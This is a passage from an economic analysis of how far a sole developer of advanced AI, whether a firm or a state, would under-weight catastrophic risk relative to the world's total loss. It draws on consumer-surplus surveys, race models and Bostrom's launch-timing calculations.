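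There are now direct estimates for AI. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026, *What is Generative AI Worth?*) asked a sample of American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a random sum between $1 and $500. The average user wanted $124.50. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Worldwide consumer revenue from the same kind of product was about $14 billion in 2025. The group's tracking page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, gives $183 billion for July 2026, though the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

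On these figures, consumers gain at least twelve times as much as the sellers. The true ratio could well be higher, because the revenue figure includes sales outside the United States and does not subtract the sellers' costs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records computing costs rising to new highs along with the companies' sales. The average is also probably too low, since 12 percent of the users turned down even $500.

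Other features of the survey also suggest a smaller C. The answers were hypothetical, and half of the users would have given up their chatbots for about $11, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also leave out harms that a working system may do to others, such as the loss of skills, which should be subtracted from C in the monopoly model.

The survey question also covers all AI tools at once, whereas a developer that delays its next system usually leaves the old ones running, so customers lose only the improvement. Even if better models caused the whole rise in value per user between the two surveys, the improvement was worth only about $37 billion a year to American users, far less than the $980 billion that would have justified skipping the test. A system capable of causing a $100 trillion disaster would presumably be much more useful than a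 better chatbot, so the present figures are a better guide to the ratio of C to B than to the size of either.

### What a sole developer could keep

All the figures for AI come from a market with many sellers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes falling prices, frequent changes among the leading models, and open-source models that cost 90 percent less than comparable closed ones. A sole developer would face none of this competition. Nordhaus attributes the erosion of the innovator's share to imitation and lost market power. Without that erosion, the share would stay at its initial 7 percent, and the break-even ratio would drop from 45 to 14.

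A monopolist could probably do much better than that by raising its price. In slides on an earlier survey of the American market in 2024, Collis reports that users valued their AI tools at an average of $98 a month, and that 27.5 percent would rather keep them than take $150 a month. If those users would also pay $150, a sole seller charging that price would collect about $41 a month per present user. Linear interpolation between the survey's points suggests that paying customers would keep about $50 of value per present user, and the remaining $7 would be lost because everyone else would go without. The seller would then capture about 45 percent of the value its product still creates. This figure is optimistic for the seller because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and because it ignores the cost of running the models.

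| Case | Developer's share of the gain | Too hasty to launch if D/L is above |
|---|---|---|
| Average American innovation (Nordhaus) | 2.2% | 45 |
| HIV drugs (Philipson and Jena) | 5% | 20 |
| Consumer chatbots in 2025–2026, counting revenue as profit | at most 8% | 13 |
| One seller charging $150 a month | 45% | 2.2 |
| A seller that charges each customer the most they would pay | 100% | 1 |

AI companies may already be charging less than they could. They charge software developers a flat price for each unit of text, and the Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* argues that such pricing suits a firm that puts growth ahead of short-term profit. Companies can change that policy later. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that licensing, agreements on intellectual property and pricing by results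 would let the company "share in the value created" in fields such as drug discovery. OpenAI's Kevin Weil then explained that this referred to partnerships with large organisations and not to the discoveries of individual users, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. A developer can also earn money indirectly by using its AI inside the company, as CNAS points out. A firm that kept its best system to itself and sold only what the system produced would not have to share the gains with users of the system.

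The drug figures are the best evidence against this objection, because the makers of HIV drugs kept only a twentieth of the value even though patents gave them a legal monopoly. But a lead in AI might be permanent, while patents expire. RAND, an American research institute, contrasts two views of a lead in artificial general intelligence. On the first, rivals invest and imitate until the lead erodes, as with earlier technologies. On the second, the leader entrenches itself permanently. The argument that a sole developer would be too cautious is much stronger on the first view, although on that view it would not remain the sole developer for long.

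A stronger monopolist, which keeps more of the gain, would launch sooner but also spend more on safety beforehand, though still too little. In the example with D at 20 and a total gain of 10, suppose the firm's share rises from 1 to 5. The highest risk of failure at which it would release the system goes from 33 to 71 percent, while the planner's limit stays at 33. The firm also has more to lose from a failure, so its stake in safety spending rises from 3 to 7, compared with society's 30.

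A state counts its citizens' gains in B and their losses in L. Suppose a country with a twentieth of the world's people develops AI alone, and both the gains and the harm would spread evenly over the world. Its share of each would be a twentieth, so it would launch at the right time even though D/L is 20. However, it would still give safety spending only a twentieth of the proper weight.

The gains might not spread evenly, though. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson 2025, published by Forethought) explores ways the leading country could end up with more than 99 percent of world output. In that analysis, if growth feeds on itself and the other countries trade, the leader has to start with more than half of world output. A country that expected to pass that point would count nearly all of the gains as its own. If it still bore only a twentieth of the harm,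 it would be far too hasty.

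## Local, exported, global and extinction-level harm

Few disasters would spread their harm evenly over the world's people, though that is the simplest assumption. An AI system that wrecked one country's power grid would do nearly all of its damage inside that country, whereas an engineered virus could reach everybody. The cost gap depends on how much of the damage falls on the developer, and what counts as damage to the developer is different for a firm than for a state.

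Contained harm stays inside the developer's own country, exported harm falls only outside it, and global harm falls on all countries. Extinction is global harm that nobody survives. The sums again cover only people now alive. Counting unborn people would raise D, especially for extinction.

### What a firm and a state can lose

A firm can lose its value, which is the profit it would have earned from then on. Because of limited liability, its owners usually lose no more than that sum. Its staff and owners can also lose their lives. A firm that cares only about profit counts an employee's death as a replacement or compensation cost, but the people who run it presumably put a high value on their own survival. As disasters get worse, L therefore stops rising at about the value of the firm, and rises again only when a disaster threatens the decision-makers' own lives.

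Harm to other people is external to the firm, even when they live in the same country. A firm worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage in its own country has a D/L of 10, even if nobody abroad loses anything.

A state can lose citizens, output, territory and power. If its government counts every citizen's loss in full, harm contained within its borders leaves no cost gap, because the government counts everyone who is harmed. If such a state is purely self-interested, it has a cost gap only when harm crosses its border.

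Power differs from the other items on the list because a state has it only relative to other states. A disaster that hits all countries alike may leave the developer's rank unchanged, and one that hits only an adversary may improve it. A state that cares about rank could therefore count some exported harm as a gain, which would make L negative.

Even when a disaster kills only a state's own citizens, its rulers may give those deaths little weight. Their own cost is then lower than the full cost, as it is for a firm. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. In one version, they assume that democracies put a higher cost on disaster than autocracies do, since democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. Raising the average cost makes the race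 safer, or at least no more dangerous. Their historical examples include an anthrax outbreak that a Soviet weapons laboratory caused in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, killing the state's own citizens.

### The four cases

The United States is an obvious example of a state that might develop advanced AI alone. It has 343 million people, according to the IMF, and the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion, so the American share is about 4.2 percent. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) uses IMF forecasts from October, which put American output this year at $32.6 trillion of the world's $128 trillion, or 25.5 percent.

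If a global disaster kills the same fraction of people everywhere and every life counts equally, D/L for the United States is 1/0.042, or about 24. If it instead destroys the same fraction of income everywhere, D/L is 1/0.255, or about 4. The next table combines these figures with hypothetical losses.

| Where the harm falls | D/L for a firm worth $1 trillion | D/L for the United States |
|---|---|---|
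| Contained: $10 trillion at home | 10 | 1 |
| Exported: $30 trillion abroad | About 30 if the disaster ruins the firm, without limit if it costs the firm nothing | Without limit, unless some of the loss comes back |
| Global but survivable: $40 trillion in all | 40 | 4 counting income, 24 counting lives |
| Extinction | 8,200 if the firm counts the lives of a million owners and employees | 4 counting income, 24 counting lives |

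In the firm's column, the ratio rises with the size of the disaster, because the firm can lose only its $1 trillion until people's lives are at stake. Borders matter to the firm only indirectly, because its home government is more likely to close it for harming voters than for harming foreigners. An exported disaster may therefore leave the firm in business. For the state, the ratio depends on where the harm falls and hardly at all on its size. It is 1 for a disaster contained within the state's borders, and would still be 1 if that disaster were ten times as bad.

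Extinction gives the state the same ratio as a survivable global disaster because it kills everyone in every country. The losses are far larger, so the state and the planner would both leave much less risk, though still in the same proportion to each other. The firm's L also rises sharply, because limited liability does not protect the owners' lives. But a firm that counts a million people still ignores more than 8 billion others. The disaster in the first example was survivable, since its $100 trillion cost is about nine months of world output.

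The American government would behave the same way whether the ratio is 4 or 24, because its own loss and the amount it would spend to prevent that loss don't change. The ratios differ because they assume planners who weigh people differently. A planner who counts income gives the average American nearly eight times the weight of the average foreigner. That is a reasonable way to add up lost output, but it is much harder to defend for deaths, although economists who value safety by what people would pay for it get a similar weighting, because richer people can pay more.

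Income itself can also be measured in two ways. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts this year's world output at $126 trillion at market exchange rates, but at $223 trillion at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. On the second measure the American share was only 14.6 percent in 2025, and the ratio rises from 4 to about 7. The IMF shares for that year give these ratios for other possible developers, if the harm is global:

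| Developer | D/L counting lives | D/L counting income at purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | 5 |
| India | 5 | 12 |
| Germany | 100 | 34 |
| A joint project of all 43 advanced economies | 7 | 2.5 |

China's ratio is between 5 and 6 whichever measure the planner uses, because its share of the world's people is close to its share of output. The American government's gap is therefore about four times as wide as China's if the planner counts lives, but narrower than China's if the planner counts income at market exchange rates. Success with AI could widen the difference between the measures. In the scenario Davidson explores, the leading country ends up with 99 percent of world output, so its ratio by income would be 1.01. If that country were the United States, its ratio by lives would still be 24.

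### Adding foreign harm and moving harm abroad

The wider a disaster reaches, the more harm the developer ignores, but a disaster that also hits the developer gives it a reason to be careful. These claims seem to conflict, but both are true because they rest on different comparisons. The first applies when losses at home stay the same and new losses appear abroad, and the second applies when the total stays the same but more of it falls at home.

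The exponential spending model shows the difference. As before, the risk starts at 10 percent, and each $23 billion of safety spending cuts it to a tenth of its previous level. The developer is a state that counts harm to all its citizens.

| | Loss at home | Loss everywhere | State's choice | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same loss at home** | | | | |
| No harm abroad | $10 trillion | $10 trillion | $46 billion, 0.1% left | $46 billion, 0.1% left |
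| Some harm abroad | $10 trillion | $40 trillion | $46 billion, 0.1% left | $60 billion, 0.025% left |
| Much harm abroad | $10 trillion | $240 trillion | $46 billion, 0.1% left | $78 billion, 0.004% left |
| **Same total loss** | | | | |
| All at home | $40 trillion | $40 trillion | $60 billion, 0.025% left | $60 billion, 0.025% left |
| A quarter at home | $10 trillion | $40 trillion | $46 billion, 0.1% left | $60 billion, 0.025% left |
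| All abroad | nothing | $40 trillion | nothing, 10% left | $60 billion, 0.025% left |

In the upper half, the state's choice never changes because it doesn't count harm abroad. The planner becomes stricter with each row, so the gap widens. In the lower half, the planner's choice stays the same, while the state's gets worse as harm shifts abroad. The gap is wider for global harm than for contained harm, and widest for exported harm.

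Foreigners can therefore be safer when a disaster would also harm the state developing the AI. Suppose that a disaster would do $30 trillion of damage, all of it abroad. The state spends nothing on safety, and foreigners face an expected loss of $3 trillion. If the same disaster would also do $10 trillion of damage at home, the state spends $46 billion on safety. This cuts the risk from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, and the foreigners' expected loss falls by a factor of 100, to $30 billion.

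In Tan's model, a sole developer that would suffer none of the harm from a catastrophe is as willing to launch an AGI as a state in a race. With the launch cost and chance of failure used earlier, either would launch any AGI worth more than $111 billion to it. If the sole developer stood to lose $10 trillion at home, its threshold would rise to $1.2 trillion, and a planner counting total losses of $40 trillion would require $4.6 trillion. In this model, ending a race would therefore not protect countries that would bear all the harm themselves.

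### What comes back after exported harm

Purely exported harm is an extreme case. When a disaster hits a country's neighbours, the country loses customers and suppliers, its investors lose property abroad, and refugees may arrive at its border. The victims may also impose sanctions or go to war.

Suppose that every dollar of damage abroad ends up costing the developer b dollars on top. Then L is b times the foreign damage, D is 1 + b times it, and D/L is

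1 + 1/b.

If each dollar of harm abroad costs the developer another ten cents, the global cost is 11 times the developer's own cost. At 33 cents, the ratio falls to 4, which is the American ratio for global harm counted by income.

Even if only a small part of the exported harm comes back to the state, its behaviour can change a great deal, because the first losses have the largest effect on the residual risk. If $1 trillion (2.5 percent) of a $40 trillion exported disaster comes back, the state in the table spends $23 billion instead of nothing, and the risk falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. If less than $100 billion comes back, the state still spends nothing.

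How much of the harm abroad would reach a country through trade depends on the country. The United States accounted for 9.9 percent of world exports in 2025, according to the IMF, against about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. Relative to the size of its economy, it exports about two fifths as much as the world average, and China about seven tenths. The countries most likely to develop advanced AI alone are thus less exposed than most to a collapse abroad. This comparison could understate the damage because it leaves out imported parts and materials, which may be harder to replace than customers. But an AI that can do most kinds of work might let its owner produce at home much of what it used to import.

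Retaliation differs from lost trade because the victims choose it and can make it as damaging as their strength allows. It never closes the gap completely. If the victims do as much damage to the developer as they suffered, D/L is 2, because the global loss includes both. Retaliation also works only if the victims know whom to blame and can hurt them. South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, as Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it, risked isolation or worse because neither superpower wanted the country to have the bomb. The government kept the programme secret. The United States was suspicious and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, but the response went little further because other countries did not know how far the work had got. South Africa built its first weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990.

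A sole developer of advanced AI might not need secrecy if its system gave it a large military advantage. In that case, the developer would fear retaliation least when its system was most powerful.

After an extinction neither mechanism can work, because nobody is left to stop buying, impose sanctions or fight. Even if somebody were, the developer would have nothing left to lose, because L already includes everything it had. The same problem appears gradually as a disaster approaches that size. A catastrophe that killed most foreigners would do enormous damage to trade but leave few people able to retaliate. Other states can act against such a risk only beforehand, by penalizing the launch itself or attacking the project, and neither changes what the developer loses if the launch goes wrong.

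### Does a shared disaster make everyone careful?

There is some evidence that the risk of harming oneself discourages dangerous actions, though not that it is enough to prevent the worst disasters. States have rarely used biological weapons, even though the treaty against them is weak. One explanation that Emery-Xu and colleagues mention is that the germs are fairly likely to infect the user. A weapon that harmed only the enemy would not have that drawback.

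A shared disaster gives each state a reason to protect only what it would lose itself. If n states would each lose the same amount, the ratio of global loss to own loss, D/L, is n for each. If all 197 economies that the IMF classifies lost the same amount, their governments would fear the disaster equally, but each would still ignore 196/197 of the global loss.

Air pollution offers a real-world comparison. After 1985, countries cut their sulphur emissions much more than their nitrogen oxide emissions. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the economist Sandler, who attributed the difference to the larger share of the benefit that a country keeps when it cuts sulphur. Both pollutants harm the country that emits them as well as others, so the size of the home share seems to have mattered. But the difference may also reflect how easy each pollutant is to regulate, because sulphur comes largely from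 power stations, which are easier to regulate than the millions of vehicles that emit nitrogen oxides.

In that paper's main model, a disaster is equally bad for both states. A footnote gives the example that "igniting the atmosphere would be equally bad for all states", an outcome that physicists on the American atomic bomb project feared. Each of the two states has some research capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers a state's performance in the race by one unit. If the winner has chosen s, the technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η measures the enmity between them.

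Suppose that even a tiny advantage in performance decides the race, and that each state knows the other's capability. A leader whose capability exceeds its rival's by Δ then chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9 and Δ is 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and wins, but has a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which it loses everything it won. The leader accepts this risk, even though the disaster would be as bad for it as for anybody else, because any more safety would let the rival win.

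*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a similar result for a disaster that costs two states the same. In its model, a state can deploy a technology now or wait to understand it better. If a disaster costs each state 1, losing the race always costs the loser less than 1. In one example losing costs 0.3, so a disaster is more than three times as bad as defeat. Yet if the most capable version a state can build carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster per attempt, the only equilibrium is for both states to deploy it at every opportunity.

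Both models suggest that a sole developer would act safely, but they leave out every drawback to safety except a worse position in the race. Without a rival, the state in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues receives s, so it chooses full safety. The state in the other model can wait until it has mastered the technology and then use it without any risk. When safety has no drawback, a developer that would lose anything at all in a catastrophe chooses as much safety as it can, whatever the size of D/L.

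The gap returns when safety itself costs money. Suppose, as an extension of the first model, that a safety level of s also costs s² in money. A lone state maximises s − s² and chooses 0.5. If one other state is friendly to the developer and would lose as much from a disaster, the planner for the two maximises 2s − s² and chooses full safety. If the other state is an enemy with an η of 0.9, the planner chooses only 0.55. The enemy expects to get just 0.1 from the developer's success, so it has little to lose from a disaster. D depends on how people would have fared without the disaster, so a developer that intends to dominate other countries can have a small cost gap because those countries would fare badly even if no disaster happened.

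### How far the harm reaches in Stafford and Trager's model

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, observe that new technologies often bring "private benefits and broadly distributed risks". In their model, two states decide in every period whether to do research, which costs 1. Research may produce a discovery and may also produce a failure, such as an accident or a tool that criminals misuse. A failure that harms both states costs each of them λ, whichever one caused it. The research cost of 1 already includes failures that hurt only the researching state, so that state counts that harm in full.

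Exported harm can also occur when the system works perfectly. Eventually one discovery turns out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the balance between states. The winner gains τ in each later period, and the loser suffers a loss of κ.

Stafford and Trager study two states that can both do research, but their payoffs also imply what a lone developer would do. In one of their examples, a period of research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery. The discovery is worth 0.9 in every later period to a state that keeps it to itself, and it has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough, with τ at 1 and κ at 4. Failures cost each state an expected 0.25 per period of research. At the discount rate they use, an income of 1 in every later period is worth 19 today. For the lone developer, a period of research therefore brings in

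0.4 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 1) × 19 = 7.6

and costs 1 + 0.25, or 1.25. It goes ahead. A planner for the two states subtracts the other state's loss from the breakthrough, which lowers the benefit to about 4.6, and counts the failures twice, which raises the cost to 1.5. The planner goes ahead as well.

If the failures also cost other countries 0.25 each, and these countries neither gain nor lose from the breakthrough, the planner would stop the research once the failures reach fifteen countries, including the developer and its rival, because the planner's cost then exceeds 4.6. The developer still compares 7.6 with 1.25, however many countries are affected. It would stop only if its own expected losses from failures rose to 6.6 per period, about 26 times their level in the example.

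Shared harm has one useful effect in the model, because it makes a state care about what others do. The leader can offer to hand over an older discovery for each new one it makes if its rival gives up research. If either side breaks the agreement, the race resumes. While the agreement holds, only the leader causes failures, so each state's expected loss from them falls from 0.5 to 0.25 per period. In the example, both sides keep the agreement if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the rival would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears being overtaken. But if failures do enough harm, the leader keeps sharing however far ahead it is, just to prevent the rival from causing them.

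The bargain creates a sole developer by agreement, but that developer's remaining failures still harm everyone else. Stafford and Trager note that their model measures only the welfare of the states in the race, so a deal that suits both of them could be good or bad for other countries. An agreement that slows the technology down might harm third parties who would benefit greatly from it. For the most dangerous technologies, a complete ban on some research might be better for humanity than any bargain between the racing states.

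## Whether fear of its own ruin would be enough

If an AI system killed everybody, the people who had decided to launch it would be among the dead. A company that counts a million lives when eight billion are at stake has an enormous cost gap on paper, but its directors may be careful anyway because they want to live. The argument that fear of its own ruin would make a sole developer careful enough has three premises:

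1. A global catastrophe would kill the people who decide whether to launch.
2. These people value survival above anything they could gain from the AI.
3. Without a rival, they can take as long as they need to make it safe.

If all three are true, the developer will choose nearly the planner's level of safety, whatever the size of D/L. The third premise is part of what it means to be a sole developer, so the argument depends on the other two. (D again covers only people now alive.)

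### The strongest version

The second premise is too strong, because people risk their lives for small gains whenever they drive to work. But a weaker premise is enough for the argument. Suppose a launch would expose everyone on Earth to the same chance of death and bring everyone the same benefits if it succeeded. It would then be a good bet for one person exactly when it was a good bet for all, so a self-interested developer would launch when the planner would. The developer's share of the harm would equal its share of the gain, which is the condition under which the monopolist's release decision was right. D/L could then be 8.2 billion without distorting the launch date.

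Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, provides a formal model that points the same way. Each of N players decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more powerful, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe that costs every player 1. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize worth π to the winner, and α measures how much a more powerful AI improves a player's odds. When all players start from the same restrictions, the gain from loosening them slightly is proportional to

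απ(N − 1)/N².

Polborn defines the game for two or more players and says that a single developer would choose a safer level. With one player (N = 1), the expression is zero. A lone player wins the prize anyway, so it chooses restrictions that are certain to be safe.

With two players, the danger can be great even if neither cares much about winning. In one of Polborn's examples, the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe, and α is 30. The formula gives two players a 42 percent chance of catastrophe in their safest equilibrium, provided the loosest restrictions would be riskier still. For ten players it gives 21 percent, since a small increase in power is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. Polborn explains that a player who is killed loses the same amount however many players there are: "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". Each player therefore has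 a constant reason for care, which does not grow with the number of victims.

Some writers argue that fear of ruin should restrain even states with rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2025) consider states that put survival first and that believe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They conclude that such states face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, likewise argues that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

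Which of the two dilemmas applies depends on the probability of catastrophe. A state whose rival holds back is in the same position as a sole developer, so the monopolist's release limit also applies to it. That limit is 1/(1 + L), where L is the state's loss from a catastrophe as a multiple of its gain from winning. The limit is 10 percent if L is 9 and 1 percent if L is 99. If the probability is above the limit, two states that trust each other would both hold back, but if it is below, each would build the AI even if it knew that the other would not.

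By the same limit, a sole developer that fears ruin will refuse very bad bets. How bad a bet must be before it refuses depends on how much it would lose from ruin compared with what it would gain from success.

### Money against years of life

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which came before the paper on national spending, calculates the highest extinction risk worth taking for the benefits of AI. In its model, AI raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but may kill everyone as soon as people start using it. The highest acceptable risk depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. It is 4.9 percent if γ is 2 and 1.9 percent if γ is 3. Even infinite consumption would raise these limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent, because consumption can bring only a limited amount of wellbeing.

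Longer life changes the result much more. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent, life expectancy doubles to 200 years and the limits rise to 29 and 26.5 percent. Jones explains that such gains are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. A person risks years of life to gain more years of life, and the value of these years doesn't fall as consumption grows.

This matters because the people in charge of a sole developer would probably be rich. Jones notes that rich people should be much less willing than poor ones to gamble their lives for higher consumption. For somebody who consumes a hundred times as much as the average American, with γ at 2, Jones's formula gives a limit of 0.05 percent for faster growth alone, compared with 4.9 percent for the average person. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 25 percent, not far below the average person's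 29 percent. The second premise is therefore quite plausible for a billionaire who could gain only more money, but much less plausible for one who expects AI to postpone old age.

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a much larger gain in lifespan. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence found treatments that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

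(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk of extinction below about 97 percent. Bostrom compares the launch to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Critics of AI often compare it to Russian roulette, but a roulette player who puts the gun down is safe, whereas people who never build superintelligence will still die of something else.

The 97 percent limit depends on the size of the gain and on how much people value distant years. If success adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33 percent. If people value each year of life 3 percent less than the one before, the limit for the full 1,400 years falls to 44 percent, because most of the extra centuries then count for little. These limits are still far above what most people would call careful. Someone who cares only about survival could favour a very dangerous launch, because they would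 eventually die without it anyway.

The same point weakens Polborn's result for a lone player. In that model, a more powerful AI is useful only for beating rivals. Suppose instead that a lone player's benefit and risk of catastrophe both rise in proportion to the AI's power, with the risk reaching 50 percent for the most powerful version. If that version's benefit is worth a tenth of what the player would lose in a catastrophe, the player still takes no risk. If it is worth 34 times that loss, as 1,360 extra years are to a person with 40 left, the player accepts a 49 percent risk.

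### Waiting for the risk to fall

The 97 percent limit, like Tan's survival threshold, comes from comparing launching now with never launching. To find the best time to launch, Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying at the usual rate. The next table lists some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that maximise the life expectancy of people now alive. The last column, derived from the paper's formula, shows the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

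| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Stop waiting at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | 97% |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

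The option to wait greatly lowers the acceptable risk. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the limit falls from 97 percent to 19. Delays are short when progress is fast, because the work is soon done, and also when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

Discounting lengthens some of the delays. If people value each year 3 percent less than the one before, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best delay is 29 years instead of zero. It returns to zero if life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now.

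Research may also go faster once the finished system exists and engineers can study it directly. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first few months after that point, at 25 percent for another year, and more slowly afterwards. The best pause is about four months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent. Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly towards the capability and pausing just before full deployment. A front-runner can pause by using up part of its lead, and a sole developer has the largest lead.

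A sole developer might also wait too long. Bostrom points out that people who are neither old nor sick may prefer to wait decades. If such people always hold power, each new group may postpone the launch again. Competition would probably prevent this, but it could happen where one developer dominates. Self-interest would then make the developer more cautious than is best for people now alive, especially the old and the sick.

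### Whose survival counts

Bostrom's paper also describes a simpler model, which Binder published in 2021. In it, a developer that wants only to survive compares the risk of launching, p, with the background danger it faces until it launches. Let h be the yearly background danger and d the yearly rate at which research reduces p. A successful launch removes the background danger for good.

Waiting a little longer lowers the chance of surviving until the launch at rate h. Meanwhile p falls at rate dp, so the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, grows at the proportional rate dp/(1 − p). The developer should wait as long as this rate is higher than h. The two are equal when

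p = h/(h + d),

and that is the risk at which it should launch. If d is 10 percent and h is 0.1 percent, the developer launches at a risk of about 1 percent. If h is 1 percent, it launches at about 9 percent. Bostrom's own model gives nearly the same rule, with the ordinary death rate as h and a small correction for deaths after a successful launch.

An actor that considers only its own survival has a larger h than humanity, because many things that would destroy the actor would leave humanity alive. A government can lose a war or fall to a revolution, and a person can die of cancer. The next table sets d at 10 percent. Its values of h for humanity and the government are illustrative, and those for individuals are calculated from the years they have left to live.

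| Whose survival counts | h | Launch when the risk is | Wait if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| A government | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| A young founder with 60 years left | 1.7% | 14% | 13 years |
| An average person with 40 years left | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| An old leader with 15 years left | 6.7% | 40% | 2 years |

The old leader has less time to wait, and so accepts forty times as much risk as somebody who wants humanity to survive, even without valuing life any less or being in a race. Caring about grandchildren would make such a leader more patient. Bostrom expects the effects of concern for relatives to roughly cancel out across the population, because the young also care about their parents, but this may not hold for the few people who make this decision.

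If the planner counts only people now alive, the average person's row is also the planner's row. A typical person running a sole developer would then launch at about the right time, so the self-preservation argument is right about timing. But both would accept a 20 percent risk, which is more than most people would expect of a "careful" developer. The young founder would wait longer than this planner, and the old leader would launch too soon. The much stricter limit in the first row applies only to someone who cares whether humanity continues, not just how long people now alive will live.

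The rule also shows what happens when outsiders give the developer a better safety technique. Suppose that the technique cuts the risk from 50 to 25 percent. The government in the table still launches at 9 percent, but it does so seven years sooner. The technique makes the launch itself safer only if it brings the risk below 9 percent straight away. (The earlier launch still benefits people who would have died in those seven years.)

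Medical progress has the opposite effect, because it gives people more time to wait. If ordinary research or weaker AI raised the remaining life expectancy of people now alive from 40 to 200 years, the limit in Bostrom's model would fall from 19 percent to about 4 percent. A sole developer is well placed to pursue this, since it can use its safer systems for medical research without worrying that somebody else will launch a superintelligence first.

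Everything so far relies on the first premise, that a catastrophe would kill the people who decide. But they might have shelters, or access to a vaccine against a pandemic that their own system helped to start. If they would survive half of the disasters that kill most other people, they face half of the risk, and by the rule above they would launch at up to twice the risk of catastrophe. The government's limit would rise from 9 percent to 18 percent.

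Bostrom, too, thinks it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would kill every human. In that paper, he treats this as a reason to accept a higher probability of misalignment, since each person would be more likely to survive it. It also weakens the self-preservation argument, because the survivors may include the people who took the risk.

### Objections to counting life-years

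Bostrom's analysis covers only the interests of people now alive, and he leaves future generations to later work. He also sets aside questions such as whether AI systems have moral status. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do harm. For example, work might move to secret military projects, or computing power might pile up during the pause and make progress more explosive when it ends.

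Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, finds these caveats inadequate. If critics complain that the conclusion is reckless, Bostrom can reply that it was only a calculation from one moral perspective, even though readers may take it as advice. Häggström fears that those readers will include people who run AI companies, and names Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He also thinks Bostrom is accountable for choosing to publish this calculation first and leave consideration of future generations for later.

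Another objection is that the calculation measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. Häggström expects most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. They may also care about future generations, as Häggström does. Overriding these preferences for people's own good would be paternalism. Häggström thinks a developer should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before it launches a superintelligence, but Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

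Häggström is guessing how people would answer, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact number. If most people would refuse a gamble that the developer accepts, the launch harms them in a way that life expectancy doesn't measure, and the true D is larger than Bostrom's method implies. The objection therefore counts against using the method as the planner's standard. It is a weaker reply to the claim that a self-interested leader might reason this way, and the worry about AI executives assumes that some would.

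A chance of extinction also differs from the certain death of part of the population. For one person, a 10 percent chance that everybody dies carries the same risk of death as the certainty that a random tenth of the population will die. Jones treats the two as equal but notes that many people feel they are not, which could justify lower limits. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can be read as the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the 97 percent limit would allow a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of humanity and gave the rest 1,400 years. A developer that could ensure it was among the survivors would have no selfish reason not to launch.

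### Safety that costs money

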